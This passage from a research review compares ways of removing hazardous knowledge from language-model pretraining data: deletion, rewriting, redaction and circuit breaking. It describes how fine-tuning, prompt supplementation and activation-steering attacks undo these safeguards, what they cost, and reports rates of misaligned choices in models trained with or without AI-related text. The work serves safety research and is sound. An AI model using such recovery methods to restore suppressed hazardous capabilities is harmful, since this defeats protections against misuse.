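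The three studies give different pictures of what leaving out harmful text does to behaviour. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Text left out | Measure | Stage of training | With the text | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages scored 1 to 5 (Maini and colleagues) | Attack success rate | After safety tuning and maths fine-tuning | 38.8% | 43.8% |
| 4chan posts, 10% of the data (Li and colleagues) | Toxicity, 0 to 100 | After pretraining | 49.5 | 41.4 |
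| The same | The same | After preference tuning | 27.5 | 38.9 |
| Most documents about AI (Tice and colleagues) | Misaligned choices | After pretraining | 45% | 31% |
| The same | The same | After instruction and preference tuning, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless | 34% | 28% |

Deletion can change propensities. It improved them in the two studies that reported results from straight after pretraining. After further training it sometimes made them worse, though not for Tice and colleagues. They did see a similar effect when they added harmful text. After tuning, the model whose pretraining included text about badly behaved AI systems throughout chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. These results better fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, that the effect of deletion on a propensity depends on the behaviour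 and on later training, and so does not reliably predict the effect on knowledge.

The timing of the added text also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, misaligned choices fell to 1% before any tuning, even though the model was trained on about a tenth as many tokens from those examples. The advantage of adding them late disappeared after tuning.

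*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also reports that safety text in the final stretch of pretraining affects how well refusals persist after later tuning. In a control, one pass through the safety text had most of the effect of repeated passes, so repetition was not the main cause. The results for one refusal test exclude 196 of its 1,000 prompts because they overlapped with the safety text. Rewritten corpora full of questions and refusals could easily overlap with test prompts in the same way.

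In the main experiment by Tice and colleagues, the researchers added text and removed none, so the model that behaved best had trained on all the ordinary documents about AI, including the bad examples. The rewrites in *Safety Pretraining* could have lowered compliance in much the same way, by giving the model many examples of careful responses to harmful subjects, even if the model lost no hazardous knowledge.

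## What did Deep Ignorance show about deletion, and what did it leave untested?

Unlike Maini and colleagues, who measured how models behave, O'Brien and colleagues measured what models know. They trained several models from scratch, most of them without documents related to biological threats. Deletion made the models much worse at answering questions about the subject, and they were still behind after long training on the missing material. The study didn't test faithful rewrites. It did test falsified ones, which the researchers expected to lower scores, but scores often rose.

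### How the filters chose what to delete

The WMDP benchmark comes with two collections of scientific papers, one of 24,453 papers that contain proxy knowledge about biological threats and one of 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used both to build a two-stage filter.

The first stage is a blocklist of suspicious terms. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 of the threat-related papers, then confirm that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

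In a test on held-out WMDP papers, the blocklist caught 98% of the threat-related ones. About 42% of the text it flagged in this test was harmless. That isn't surprising, since its terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", and plenty of harmless pages contain two such terms.

It's harder to tell how many relevant web pages the blocklist missed. In a second check that included web pages, it again caught 98%. But the researchers had taken those pages from the ones the blocklist flagged, so this check could not reveal the pages it had missed. The velmite recipe is written in everyday words like "pear juice" and "copper spoons", and a real recipe in such plain language might contain none of the blocklist's 6,178 terms.

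The second stage is a classifier, a small model called ModernBERT-Large that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The WMDP collections contain only scientific papers, so the researchers worried that the classifier would miss the same knowledge in other kinds of text. They had a Llama model rewrite each threat-related paper as a lecture, an article and an exam, and labelled the results as threat-related too. For lectures and articles, they told the Llama model to keep all the technical terms and numbers.

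Those lectures and articles differ from faithful rewrites only in the warnings. The researchers treated them as just as deserving of deletion as the original papers. A classifier trained this way should also flag many faithful rewrites of hazardous documents, whatever their tone.

The classifier gives each passage a probability of being threat-related, and the researchers set the cut-off at only 0.0105, because they preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. They combined the two stages into two main filters:

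- The *strong filter* deletes everything that the blocklist flags, in both pretraining and annealing.
- The *weak filter* does the same in pretraining. In annealing, it deletes a flagged document only if the classifier also scores it above the cut-off, which removes 4.96% of the annealing documents.

Even the weak filter deleted some documents that seem harmless. A random sample of what it deleted from the annealing text includes a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that Covid cut short, and a forum question about protecting computer code. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure how often their filters deleted harmless training documents, because labelling enough of the data would have been very difficult.

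### The training runs

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in annealing. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, and the rest was mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions or instructions with their answers. The researchers included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for deletion to make a visible difference. They stopped at 550 billion tokens because the unfiltered model had reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and they used the rest of their budget on filtered models.

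The models had the same design and training settings, and differed only in their data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this shows what filtering causes, which seems right for the filter as a whole. But to keep the amount of training equal, they had to make up for the deleted text. The filtered models went through their remaining text slightly more than once. Under the weak filter, the researchers also replaced the deleted annealing documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the share of science stayed about the same. That model therefore trained on fewer hazardous biology documents and more harmless ones. This is a sensible way to delete documents, but the scores reflect the filler as well as the deletion.

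### What the models knew afterwards

The researchers gave the models two closed-book tests based on WMDP-Bio, with unsuitable questions removed. These were an ordinary multiple-choice test and a cloze test, which compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer without showing it the list of options. Random guessing would score 25% on either test. The last column of the table averages four tests of general ability, covering academic knowledge, common sense and reading.

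| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

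On the cloze test, deletion lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, it lowered scores by 6 to 9 points, but the filtered models kept between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

This difference has at least two possible explanations. The filtered models may have learned some of the facts from documents that the filters missed. Or they may have learned very little and still be able to pick the most plausible-sounding of four options. The cloze scores favour the second explanation, because the cloze format doesn't give the models any options to compare.

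However, the cloze test seems to miss some real knowledge. Gemma-3 4B, a public model from Google, beat the unfiltered model by about 9 points on the multiple-choice test but scored almost the same on the cloze test. So a model that scores near 25% on the cloze test may still have learned something about the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues did rule out one other explanation, that their filters might have left the models less practised at multiple-choice questions in general by deleting exam-like text. To check this, they fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points.

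The scores don't show which of the four filters is best. The multiple-choice test has 868 questions, so a score near 35% has a margin of error of about 3 points from the choice of questions alone. The strong filter deletes nearly twice as many annealing documents as the weak filter, yet its multiple-choice score is slightly higher and its cloze score slightly lower.

General ability barely changed. The weak-filter model's average was higher than the unfiltered model's, mostly because it scored 54.1% against 47.1% on LAMBADA, a reading test that involves predicting the last word of a passage. It is hard to see why deleting virology would help with that, and elsewhere the paper gives the unfiltered model 51.9% on the same test, so much of the improvement may be noise in the testing. The safer conclusion is that deletion did no obvious harm to general ability on these tests.

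### How circuit breaking compares

Developers can also try to suppress knowledge after training. Deep Ignorance compared deletion with circuit breaking, the suppression method that earlier tests had found most resistant to tampering.

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its internal activity. Call this list $h$ in the original model and $h'$ in the model after circuit breaking. The method adds a small set of trainable weights at several layers and trains them towards two goals. On harmless text, $h'$ should stay close to $h$. On hazardous text, $h'$ should be orthogonal to $h$, meaning that

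$$h' \cdot h = 0$$

If this works, later layers can no longer use the information that the original activity carried, and the model stops giving coherent answers on the subject. Deep Ignorance applied this method at six of the model's 32 layers. It also tested a variant with latent adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the model's internal activity to bring back the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to resist.

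On the closed-book tests alone, deletion and circuit breaking did about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple choice and deletion slightly better on the cloze test. Attacks through the prompt also had mixed results. Circuit breaking held up better when the researchers put sixteen example questions with answers in the prompt, but deletion held up better on average when they used an automated search to find a string of characters that would draw out correct answers.

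The researchers first fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia articles. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their WMDP-Bio scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. WikiText isn't about biological threats, so it is very unlikely to have taught the models the answers. The knowledge must already have been in the weights, and circuit breaking had only kept the models from using it.

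A model trained on rewritten documents could resemble either a filtered model or a circuit-broken one. Closed-book scores would be a poor way to tell which, because filtered and circuit-broken models scored so similarly on them.

### How much fine-tuning did deletion withstand?

In a harder attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 threat-related papers. Many WMDP-Bio questions are based on papers from this collection, so it's nearly ideal training data for the test. The researchers trained on the papers twice over, which came to 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added weights. Attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

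The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. The filtered models also improved, but finished noticeably below the unfiltered model. Combining deletion with circuit breaking gave more protection against some attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and put the relevant passage in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues call deletion tamper-resistant because the filtered models' scores stayed below the baseline after the attack. This is a fairly weak test, since a model could learn a lot of the subject and still score below the baseline. They say they don't expect deletion to hold up against unlimited training on good data.

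It would be more informative to measure how much training it takes to close the gap completely. *DETER* does this with medicine as the stand-in for a hazardous subject. It counts how many tokens of medical text a model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. An experimenter could then say, for example, that a model trained on rewrites catches up after a tenth of the text that a filtered model needs.

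In absolute terms, 305 million tokens isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They suggest that the real obstacle may be finding good text, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. I find this only partly convincing as a defence of deletion, because the papers came from PubMed, a public database, so an attacker would only have to pay for selecting them. Text that explains a truly dangerous procedure may be much harder to find, though.

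An attacker might also try to get the deleted documents. To simulate this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the weak-filter model on the 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier had scored highest. These documents raised the model's scores less than the same number of tokens from the WMDP papers did, especially on the cloze test. They expect that the difference would shrink if the attacker had everything the filters had removed.

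In another attack, the researchers searched for a small change to the model's internal activity that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied that change during the real test. The attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple choice, but not on the cloze test. A change fitted to 32 questions can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of others. The researchers suspect that the change made the models better at using general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would mean that a model's score can rise without any gain in knowledge.

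### What happened when the researchers added falsified papers

The closest the study came to testing rewriting was an experiment with false information. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that if ignorance makes a model harder to teach, false beliefs might make it even harder. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related WMDP papers in two ways.

In the *weak* version, Claude was told to leave common knowledge alone and replace the numbers, technical terms and names in the advanced material with wrong ones that a non-expert would believe. A weakly falsified page about velmite might say that the stone must soak in plum vinegar for four hours. In the *strong* version, Claude was told to keep the subject of each paragraph but replace the information about it with school-level vocabulary about the parts of a cell. A strongly falsified page might say that velmite is a round membrane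 that keeps its copper in the nucleus.

The researchers added each set of falsified papers to the training of a model that had the strong filter. Deep Ignorance reports that they mixed the falsified papers into the annealing text, but O'Brien and colleagues list this step as post-training on the page where they released the models. The difference matters because a model that sees the falsified papers among 50 billion other tokens might learn less from them than one that trains on them separately at the end.

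The falsified papers helped little. They seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn during the fine-tuning attack, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Against the other attacks, they were no better than deletion alone and sometimes made the models less resistant. Training on false biology also often raised the models' scores for proxy knowledge, although the researchers had expected it to lower them.

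O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the falsified papers still sounded like biology, which made the models better at exploiting weaknesses in the tests. A model that has seen many false papers about velmite might learn that soaking times are usually a few hours. It could then rule out "nine seconds" and "nine weeks" and have a better chance of picking "nine hours" without having seen the right answer.

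The second explanation is that the false beliefs didn't take hold because the falsehoods probably didn't agree with one another, since Claude rewrote each paper separately. If one page gives the soaking time as four hours and the next gives it as thirty, the model has no consistent false fact to learn. The researchers found their result surprising partly because an earlier experiment at Anthropic had changed models' beliefs with invented documents.

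Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers present them as speculation. Some true facts may also have survived. The weak version was meant to preserve anything below college level, and a model that rewrites thousands of papers will probably leave some advanced details unchanged too. The test questions are based on papers from the same collection, so one of those details could easily answer a question. An experimenter could check this by giving a model the falsified papers and counting how many test questions it can answer from them.

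*DETER* reports that combining deletion with active suppression of a subject during pretraining made it substantially harder to teach the model that subject later than deletion alone did. Deletion alone may therefore not be the best available method, even though adding falsified papers to it gave a disappointing result.

### What the falsified papers imply for rewriting

If the first explanation is right, a model's WMDP-Bio score can go up because it was trained on more biology text, even if that text is wrong. This complicates any comparison between rewriting and deletion. Suppose a model trained on rewrites scores 31% on the cloze test and one trained after deletion scores 25%. The extra 6 points might come from hazardous facts that survived the rewriting, or only from familiarity with the vocabulary. A rewrite that removes details could look worse than deletion because of the vocabulary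 alone, even if it contained nothing dangerous.

The result is a weak reason to expect that faithful rewrites won't match deletion. Such rewrites contain the true facts as well as the vocabulary, so they should raise scores at least as much as falsified papers do, unless the warnings somehow interfere with learning.

The evidence is weak because the experiment differs greatly from a test of faithful rewriting. The falsified papers had no warnings or educational frame. They were versions of the WMDP papers, not replacements for the documents the filters had deleted, and the WMDP papers are much closer to the test questions than a typical flagged web page is. The falsified papers also appeared only late in training. Because the facts in them were meant to be false, the experiment can't show how well a model learns true facts from a rewritten document.

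### What the study left untested

O'Brien and colleagues report only one training run for each version of the data, so the paper doesn't show how much the scores would change if they retrained the same model on the same data from a different random starting point. The error bars show how much the results varied when they repeated the attacks several times.

Deep Ignorance's list of released models supports the same conclusion. It includes one finished model for each combination of filters and, for each pretraining filter, one checkpoint (a saved copy) from just before annealing. The four filtered models in the table therefore probably come from only two pretraining runs, each of which the researchers continued with two different annealing mixtures.

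The main result is still unlikely to be a fluke, since all four filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one on both tests. Repeated runs matter more when comparing rewriting with deletion, because the difference might be only a point or two. We can't tell from the study whether a difference that small is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

The released models also include one with a much lighter filter, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. The paper doesn't report this model's scores, which would help show how much text a developer needs to delete or rewrite.

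Deep Ignorance covers a single subject. The researchers took their blocklist terms from the papers on which the WMDP-Bio questions are based, so the filter was unusually well suited to removing the answers. A developer who doesn't know in advance which facts matter would probably get a smaller effect. This limitation applies to rewriting as much as to deletion.

The models were also not very capable, even when they were new. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public model of similar size, scored 72.4%. A more capable model might work out some of the deleted facts from the biology left in its training data. Deep Ignorance also measured the models' knowledge only with four-option multiple-choice questions, which don't test whether a model can put facts together into a procedure.

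The modest scores make it hard to compare methods. On the cloze test, only about 10 to 12 points separate the unfiltered model from the filtered ones, and any model trained on rewrites would probably score somewhere in between. To tell whether rewriting works as well as deletion or only half as well, an experimenter would have to detect a difference of 5 or 6 points.

No model in Deep Ignorance was trained on faithful rewrites in place of the deleted documents. The researchers had produced about 60,000 lectures, articles and exams from the threat-related papers, but used them only to train and check the classifier. A full rewriting arm would have been a much bigger job, because a model would have had to rewrite all of the roughly 35 million pretraining documents and 8 million annealing documents that the blocklist flagged.

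## Do other deletion experiments agree?

Other teams have also found that deletion reduces what a model knows about subjects as different as medicine and viral proteins. Their results seem to conflict on how long the effect lasts after fine-tuning. In one study, a model trained on filtered data caught up after about 0.1 million tokens of medical text, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after 305 million tokens of threat-related papers. Most of this conflict probably comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

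### A small drop in Anthropic's models

Chen and colleagues deleted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples each. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that additional documents replaced the deleted ones.

On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, cutting the margin over random guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on harmless subjects showed no significant drop. The direction of the result agrees with *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that deletion had little to remove. The researchers also tried several cut-offs for the filter and highlighted one that worked well, which may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

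Their most useful finding for anyone planning an experiment is a failure. They had no labelled web pages to test their classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful documents that answered WMDP questions and harmless ones that answered ordinary science questions. The best classifier on this test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with a description of what counts as harmful. Its F1 score was 0.96, where 1 means finding every harmful document and flagging no harmless ones. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

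Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers scanned it with the small model and, in one version of the filter, added Claude as a second step. Pretraining on data from this two-step filter slightly raised the WMDP score compared with no filtering. The drop to 30.8% came from filtering with the small model alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the machine-written test documents.

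A bad filter would also spoil a comparison between deletion and rewriting. If it flags the wrong pages, the hazardous ones stay in the training data under both methods, and the two methods look equally good.

### Redacting a page instead of deleting it

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to keep models good at related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. They deleted whole medical documents from the training data for some models and filtered individual medical tokens for others.

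They filtered tokens in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. The training loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In *token removal*, a placeholder also takes the place of each medical token, so the model never reads it.

Token removal redacts a document, which is a step between deleting it and rewriting it. A redacted velmite page would still include the fact that the stone keeps bread fresh, but it would have gaps in place of "cold pear juice" and "nine hours". The result is close to a detail-removing rewrite. The main differences are that no model adds new text, such as warnings, and that the gaps show where the facts were.

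Rathi and Radford express the effect as a *compute slowdown*, where compute means the amount of calculation that goes into training. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each model's loss on medical text against its compute. The resulting line gives the compute $C(\ell)$ that an unfiltered model would need to reach a loss of $\ell$. If a filtered model used compute $C_f$ and reached a medical loss of $\ell_f$, then

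$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C(\ell_f)}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document deletion and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. That means the model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

These slowdowns correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is compute and the exponent is invented for illustration, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 1.4 times the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean 2.4 times. The larger slowdown probably also depends on extrapolating the line beyond the models the researchers trained. If compute grew with the square of model size, as it does when training data grows in proportion to the model, their largest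 model used about 900 times as much compute as their smallest.

Results on other tests were less extreme. On two medical exams, models trained on data filtered either way scored close to chance. On open-ended health questions, token removal cut the correctness of answers at least tenfold, while document deletion had a milder effect.

Redaction beat deletion here, but the token filter also removed medical sentences from pages about farming or the news, which a document filter leaves alone. So this comparison doesn't show that redacting a given page works better than deleting it. It does suggest that a model can stay very ignorant of a subject while training on the harmless remainder of the pages, which is encouraging for rewrites that remove details. However, a developer who rewrites only the flagged pages would lose the advantage redaction had from filtering the other pages too.

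The evidence is not encouraging for faithful rewrites. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the model trained with token removal needed about four times as much text to catch up as the one trained with loss masking. A plausible reason is that a model learns something from reading facts even when it isn't trained to predict them. With a faithful rewrite, the model reads the facts and also learns to predict them.

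### Larger models lose more

The slowdown from both kinds of filtering grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The researchers trained models on general text and virology, leaving out Lisp code and papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics. As the models grew, they fell further behind unfiltered models on the missing subjects but stayed close on the rest.

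The researchers tentatively suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further improvement has to come from text on the subject itself. Their design makes this explanation more credible because they kept general scientific papers in every model's training data and processed them in the same way as the cybersecurity and physics papers. A model therefore couldn't fall behind merely because it had never seen a document formatted like a paper.

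The trend holds even for models that don't read human language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing letters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement with laboratory results. Going from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

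Deletion therefore had a larger effect on larger models in three studies with different data. But the largest of these models has 5 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses. The evidence is also weakest for the largest models tested, because Roland and colleagues trained only one model per setting at 2 billion weights and above.

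Model size therefore also matters when comparing deletion with rewriting. If a model were too small to learn the soaking time of velmite from a faithful rewrite, the two methods would appear to have the same effect.

### Documents that the filter misses

Two groups have tried to make models less sensitive to the filter's mistakes. They let the model train on the unwanted text but confine what it learns from that text to a part that developers can remove.

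Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They set aside a small part of each layer. When the model trained on a story labelled as Spanish, only that part changed. After training, they set all the weights in that part to zero.

They then left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, to imitate a filter that misses documents. With deletion, the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few stories got through. With the other method, it improved much less. One model trained that way on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Once the small part had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled stories mostly changed that part as well.

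Roland and colleagues use a similar method, with a separate removable module for each subject. When every document had the right label, removing a module worked about as well as deletion. When half of the data had no labels, removing modules worked better. The model trained after deletion was as good on the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training, while the model with its modules removed was only as good as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through.

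Rewriting shares deletion's weakness here, but removable parts have drawbacks too. Shilov and colleagues' method used 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance, and Roland and colleagues concede that theirs would complicate training at a large company.

### Why do 0.1 million and 305 million tokens both seem right?

The apparent conflict over durability comes from *DETER*, which deleted the most medical fifth of a corpus of educational web pages, trained models on the rest, and then fine-tuned them on medical papers from PubMed. A filtered model with a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of this text to predict other PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

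They also tested active suppression. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, they took a step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. A billion-weight model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about twenty times as many.

Here is how the attacks on models trained after deletion compare. The percentages are shares of the number of tokens in pretraining.

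| Study | Deleted subject | Weights | What had to recover | Fine-tuning tokens on the subject | Did it recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Biological threats | 6.9 billion | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio questions | 305 million (0.06%) | No |
| *DETER* | Medicine | 1 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million (0.0005%) | Yes |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia articles about biology | 85 to 92 million (2.3% to 2.5%) | Yes |
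| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion (0.25% to 0.42%) | Yes |

*Deep Ignorance* measured how well a model answers questions, while *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical papers. A model can get better at predicting papers without learning much medicine, because most of the tokens in a paper are ordinary words, and much of the rest follows conventions, such as the way authors report a sample size. Each fine-tuning step in this attack used about 41,000 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is only two or three steps, which is probably too few for a model to learn medicine.

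The study's results support this explanation. For three smaller models, the researchers also measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions. The filtered model with 521 million weights had a loss 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, and still 1.54 higher once it had caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed papers. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. So the 0.1 million tokens restored the ability to predict medical papers but none of the measured ability to answer medical questions.

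Using PubMed papers probably made catching up easier. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so the format of the papers was new to it too. A filtered model could catch up partly by learning the format, while still knowing less medicine. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the models both trained and recovered on Wikipedia, so there was little new format to learn. They needed more than 800 times as many tokens to catch up as the largest filtered model in *DETER*. Biology articles made up about 137 million tokens of the original Wikipedia data, so catching up took over 60% as much biology text as deletion had removed.

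This comparison is suggestive, but the attacks also differed in strength. *DETER* searched for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that let each model catch up fastest. A less carefully tuned attack would need more text to catch up.

Medicine is a broad subject that overlaps with biology, nutrition and everyday life, so a model trained after deletion still knows a lot that helps it predict a medical paper. A narrow hazardous procedure offers less to build on. A model can't work out from general knowledge of stones that velmite must soak for nine hours. Breadth affected the results even within the protein study. At 650 million weights, the filtered model needed less than half as much compute to catch up on dangerous human viruses as it did on a large mixed group that included the viruses that infect bacteria.

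**Documents the filter missed.** The filter in *DETER* caught 99% of medical documents in a test, and the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught about the same share of threat-related documents. But medical text is so common that the largest filtered model still trained on roughly 20 million tokens of it, if the test results hold for the whole corpus and the documents are of similar length. The fine-tuning attack then added only 0.1 million tokens. Text on biological threats is much rarer, so the same error rate would leave far less of it in the training data.

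**Model size** probably explains little of the conflict. In *DETER*, the filtered models needed 0.13 million tokens at the smallest size and 0.10 million at the largest, so there is no sign that a model seven times larger would need thousands of times more. Larger protein models did need more text. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning but had also lost more, and the greater loss outweighed the faster learning.

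The *Deep Ignorance* result is therefore better evidence about hazardous facts, and the 0.1 million tokens should not count as proof that deletion fails almost at once. But *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show that deletion is expensive to undo, because training on more tokens costs little. The protein models needed up to 1.3 billion tokens, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring even the largest model would cost only $47 to $79, at $4 an hour for a high-end chip. They conclude that deletion is not durable against an attacker who has the relevant data.

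They also estimate that an attacker could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. That goes too far, because their figure is the price of an attack that left the filtered models short of the unfiltered one. Nobody has shown what a full recovery would cost, but it would be surprising if the missing part cost thousands of times more.

Active suppression may do more than delay the recovery of format. When the suppressed model with 521 million weights caught up on PubMed papers, its loss on medical answers was 2.32 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.54 for deletion alone. By then it had trained on thirteen times as much medical text. Suppression is a harder standard for rewriting to meet than deletion, although the researchers tested it only on medicine and with one pretraining run per model.

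### Can deletion be precise?

A more basic doubt about deletion is whether any filter can be both narrow enough and effective enough. Even if a developer deletes all text about weapons, a capable model may work out much of the subject from ordinary chemistry and biology, and deleting those too would make the model useless to scientists. The small drop that Chen and colleagues found is consistent with this doubt, though a weak unfiltered model would also explain it.

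The protein study gives some evidence on the other side. Deleting every viral protein and its close relatives removed 4.8% of the data and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 in the 650-million-weight model. Deleting only the proteins of viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the data and still raised the loss by 0.102. The damage from this narrower filter was largely limited to the virus families it removed. But a protein sequence is closer to an arbitrary fact than a laboratory method is. A chemist who has forgotten a method can often reconstruct it, and perhaps a capable model can too.

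Kyle O'Brien (2026), who led *Deep Ignorance*, has answered such doubts by pointing to that study. O'Brien had also expected harmful and harmless biology knowledge to be hard to separate, but the filtered models did better than expected. O'Brien now wants to know whether developers can delete knowledge of how to attack computer systems without making models worse at ordinary programming.

O'Brien, however, has become more pessimistic about durability. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that deletion alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing text in the prompt, and worried that *Deep Ignorance* had "painted a too rosy picture". When writing that paper, O'Brien thought that someone who already had the right documents would gain little from a model. Models can now do much of the work themselves, so a model that can use a document may help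 even someone who already has it. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve. If so, a rewriting method that matched deletion perfectly would fail at about the same time.

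## Which training runs would make the comparison fair?

A fair comparison needs more than one model trained after deletion and one trained on rewrites, because a rewrite differs from the original in several ways at once. Its framing and wording are new, a machine wrote it, it is usually shorter, and it may contain fewer facts. If the two models differed in what they knew, experimenters couldn't tell which of these changes was responsible. They can separate the changes by training more models, so that for each change there are two models that differ in that change and little else.

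### Seven versions of the training data

An arm is one version of the training data together with the models trained on it. All the arms should start from the same corpus and list of flagged documents, and differ only in what replaces those documents. The table shows what would happen to one instruction from the velmite recipe.

| Arm | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Originals | Soak it in cold pear juice for nine hours. |
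| Deletion | An ordinary page about mending bicycles |
| Faithful cautionary rewrite | Glowing velmite can blind you, so never try this. People left the stone in cold pear juice for nine hours. |
| Faithful neutral paraphrase | The stone goes into cold pear juice and stays there for nine hours. |
| Detail-removing cautionary rewrite | Glowing velmite can blind you, so never try to make it. |
| Detail-removing neutral paraphrase | Some people treat velmite to make it glow. |
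| Deletion plus rewritten harmless text | A machine-written version of the page about mending bicycles |

**Framing.** The faithful cautionary rewrite and the faithful neutral paraphrase both include the nine-hour figure, but only the cautionary rewrite adds a warning. A difference between the two training runs therefore shows the effect of the framing.

The two neutral paraphrases are framed the same way, but only the faithful one contains the recipe. Comparing models trained on each shows how much a model learns from the hazardous facts themselves.

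Neither deletion arm contains anything about velmite. People wrote the replacement text in one arm and a machine wrote it in the other, so comparing the two shows how machine-written text affects the scores.

The practical question is whether the faithful cautionary rewrite leaves a model knowing more than deletion does, and comparing other pairs helps to explain the answer. Comparing the originals with the faithful neutral paraphrase shows whether new wording makes facts easier to recall. Comparing the detail-removing neutral paraphrase with the rewritten harmless text shows how much a model gains from familiarity with a subject alone. That familiarity may explain why scores rose when O'Brien and colleagues trained models on falsified papers.

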